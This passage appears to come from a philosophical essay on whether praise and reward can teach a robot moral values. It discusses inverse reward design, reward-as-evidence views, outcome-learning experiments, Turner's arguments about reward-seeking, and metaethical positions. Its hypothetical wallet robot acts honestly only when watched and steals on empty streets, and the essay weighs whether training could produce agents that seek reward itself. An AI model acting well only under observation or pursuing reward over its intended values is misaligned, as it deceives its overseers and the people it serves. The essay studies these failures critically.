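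Varied judges help separate the cues that earn praise. If one owner loves compliments, another hates them and a third is deaf, only returning the wallet earns thanks from all three. This distinguishes honesty from flattery, just as moving the coin around the level distinguishes the coin from its usual location. Varying the judges corrects for tastes that differ between them but not for blind spots they share, and no judge can respond to what they never find out.

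### Praise as evidence

A learner could also take the ambiguity into account. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what she wants, not as the definition of it. In the paper's example, Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers it to use dirt paths instead of grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward does not penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight into the lava.

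Their robot asks which true aims would have led Alice to write this reward, given the places she was thinking of. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how good the robot's behaviour *in training* would be by the true reward, and β is how competent the robot takes Alice to be. Training contained no lava. A true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it therefore give the same V, and the robot cannot rule out either. It plans cautiously and goes round.

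On an empty street, the wallet robot could stay uncertain about whether its training taught it to value honesty or only being seen to be honest. Suppose it gives the two standards even odds. If honesty matters, returning the wallet is worth 1 and keeping it is worth −1. If only being seen matters, returning it is worth 0 and keeping it is worth 0.2, for the time saved. Returning then averages 0.5 and keeping averages −0.4. The worst result is 0 for returning and −1 for keeping, so a cautious robot that compares only worst results also returns the wallet. Either way, the robot acts well without having settled which standard its training expressed. If the second standard strongly favoured keeping the wallet, caution would not settle the choice, and the robot would do better to ask someone.

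De Font-Reaulx (2026) defends a similar view of human and animal minds in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at a symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning. He argues that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. Someone who produces the signal artificially learns nothing about basic value and can discount the signal, as they would a known optical illusion. He notes that a standard learning method still reaches the right values if the signal is correct on average, but fails if the signal misleads systematically, as when the taste of sugar stands in for healthy eating.

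This is the most promising of the three replies for a designer, because the learner no longer has to assume that each rebuke or compliment is correct. But the designer must still tell it what praise and blame are evidence of. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the evidence as being about the designer's wishes, so a robot built by a pickpocket would correctly infer that he wants wallets. For de Font-Reaulx, basic value is whatever quantity regulates an agent's motivation. His example is Kurt, who aims at holiness, and whose behaviour we can explain even if nothing in the world is holy. To infer what is right, a robot would still need to know how reliable people's praise is as evidence of rightness, and it cannot learn this from praise alone, as in the case of the thanks for opening wallets.

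### Learning from what happens next

Outcomes could provide an independent check, since an act has consequences whether or not anyone praises it. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments, with 2,328 participants, on how people learn from outcomes. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and cost–benefit reasoning favoured the other. After each choice, they read what happened. For some participants, the cost–benefit choice always turned out well overall and the rule-following choice badly. For the rest, it was the other way round.

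In the first experiment, the share of participants choosing by costs and benefits rose from 51.8% to 68.2% when such choices turned out well and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% when they did not, although nobody praised or criticised the participants. In the last experiment, some participants applied what they had learned to what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers, about two hours later. Those for whom cost–benefit choices had turned out well agreed more readily with harming some people to help others, and gave more to charities that support contested kinds of medical research. This transfer appeared in people who seemed to have learned about the two *strategies*. When Maier and colleagues averaged over all participants in their third experiment, they could not detect an effect on donations.

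Many participants learned something different from the same kind of feedback. In the second experiment, learning about strategies best explained the choices of 89% of participants for whom weighing costs had worked, but only 28% of those for whom following rules had worked. Most of the participants in the rules group seemed to have learned whether it is better to act or to hold back. People can misread a moral lesson much as the agent in the maze did. The researchers could tell only because they had varied whether following the rule meant acting.

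Maier and colleagues treat a person's own moral evaluation of the decision as the reward, so participants had to recognise an outcome as bad before they could learn from it. The experiment therefore does not show that outcomes can teach people what is good. Similarly, a robot could discover that its owner lost her flat because it kept her rent money. It could learn from this that it had done wrong only if it already counted the loss of her home as bad.

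### Caring about wallets, reward or rightness

Moral evaluation in humans may be a product of such learning. Julia Haas, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that minds represent states of affairs and also, at a fundamental level, rank them as better or worse. In *The Evaluative Mind* (Haas, 2023), she supports this with evidence that some dopamine neurons behave like the error term in reinforcement learning, and that learned value influences what people look at and attend to.

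People take account of consequences and personal harm when they judge an act. The philosopher Joshua May took this as evidence that they reason from moral rules. In *Valuation mechanisms in moral cognition*, Haas (2019) replies that a general capacity for valuation could also explain it. *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help in designing moral AI*, an article from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, extends her view to abstract objects of value such as equality and justice.

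If Haas is right, being a learned number does not prevent the wallet robot's 0.875 from being a moral evaluation. But the mechanism she describes values a cup of coffee in the same way as justice, so it cannot be what makes an evaluation moral. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Haas and her co-authors published in *Nature* in 2026, recognises a similar gap. It distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. A robot that returns wallets only when someone is watching performs well on a busy street but lacks moral competence.

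Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a learner need not come to care about reward itself, even though training increases the reward it gets. When a robot earns reward for binning rubbish, the update strengthens the processes that led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it, but need not create a desire for reward. Turner added that selecting agents for high reward also selects them for everything that went with it. If the goal is the only red object, training equally favours agents that seek red objects and agents that seek reward.

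Turner's argument weakens the case that praise must produce an agent that craves praise. But it gives no particular reason to expect the agent to value honesty, which is only one of the things that went with the praise. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a dispute with the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner has since become less doubtful that reward-seeking could arise, because language models already have the concept of reward when this training begins, and the updates could strengthen their existing thoughts about it.

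Even an agent with good values may care about morality in the wrong way. The philosopher Michael Smith contrasts a person who cares about the things that are in fact right, such as helping a friend or telling the truth, with one who cares about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call the first concern *de re* and the second *de dicto*. Smith thinks that a good person has the first, and that being moved only by the second makes a fetish of morality. For example, a friend who visits you in hospital solely because it is the right thing to do is not moved by concern for you.

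Smith used the contrast to argue against *externalism*, the view that judging an act to be right motivates people only if they also have a separate desire. When good people change their minds about what is right, their motives reliably change too. Smith argued that externalists can explain this only by attributing the fetishist's desire to every good person. Bosco (2025) disputes that this argument defeats externalism.

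For a robot, each kind of concern has a weakness. If it cares only about returning wallets, it has no reason to stop when it learns that some wallets hold a stranger's keys. If it cares only about whatever is right, it will stop, but it acts on beliefs about rightness that the pickpockets may have given it. A robot that treats praise as evidence seems to need something like the second concern, since it is trying to find out what to value. This concern looks less like a fetish when the robot is unsure. A decent person who doesn't know whether to open a wallet also wants to know what would be right, and can care about the owner at the same time.

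### Five answers to the title question

Whether praise can ground a moral evaluation depends partly on what there is for the evaluation to answer to. The table compares five views:

| View | What moral judgements answer to | What praise can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism | The actual attitudes of a person or community | Direct reports of the standard, if sincere |
| Ideal observer theory | What an informed and impartial judge would approve of | Evidence that needs correcting for ignorance and bias |
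| Naturalist realism | Natural facts, such as what meets human needs | Evidence, and perhaps the link that fixes what "right" refers to |
| Non-naturalism | Moral facts that are not natural facts | Evidence only if people can somehow detect those facts |
| Expressivism | No independent fact, since judgements express attitudes or plans | Training in the attitudes themselves |

Simple subjectivism gives the most favourable answer. It removes the question of whether a community's attitudes are correct, but a robot can still misunderstand them. A community that disapproves of theft usually disapproves of secret theft too, so a robot that steals on empty streets has misunderstood the community's attitude, even though its behaviour is consistent with all the praise it received. Subjectivism also implies that a robot that learned to value theft among pickpockets would have learned the truth about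 right and wrong there. Most people find this implication the hardest to accept.

Ideal observer theory avoids that result, but the designer then has the difficult task of estimating what an ideal observer would approve of. Naturalist realism allows a check that does not depend on anyone's approval. If goodness consists in meeting human needs, a designer can measure whether people in the robot's town are healthier and safer, and can discount praise that goes with harm. But the designer has to be right about which natural facts matter, and the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment challenges the claim that the facts regulating local praise are the right ones.

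The gap is widest under non-naturalism. If rightness is not a natural property, it is unclear how it could influence the owners' thanks, and so why their thanks should indicate it. The same problem arises for the owners' moral beliefs. A non-naturalist who explains how humans know what is right, perhaps by reflection, would have some idea of what the robot lacks. The robot could then learn some of what humans know from their praise, as someone who has never been in a laboratory can learn chemistry from a textbook.

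For expressivists, calling theft wrong expresses disapproval of it or a plan to avoid it, so the robot's values need to be the right kind of attitude rather than match a moral fact. Michael Smith's *The Refined Moral Problem* (2023) restates the puzzle that makes this view attractive. Moral judgements seem to be beliefs about objective facts, and they seem to motivate, yet motivation seems to require a desire as well as a belief. Expressivists deny that moral judgements are beliefs about objective facts. The wallet robot's action values fit their view fairly well, because raising the value of an act makes the robot more inclined to do it, without any further desire. Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) makes the related argument against realists that knowing the normative facts still leaves open whether to consult them, whereas deciding what to do settles the matter.

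But an inclination to return wallets is less than a moral attitude, since the robot, unlike Jane, feels no guilt and has no view about what others do. Under expressivism, then, the robot's values do not have to match any moral fact, but they must involve more than an inclination to act if they are to count as moral attitudes. People can also still condemn the values of the robot trained by pickpockets. When they say that it has learned to value something wrong, they are expressing their own disapproval of theft, which they do not have to withdraw even though the pickpockets feel differently.
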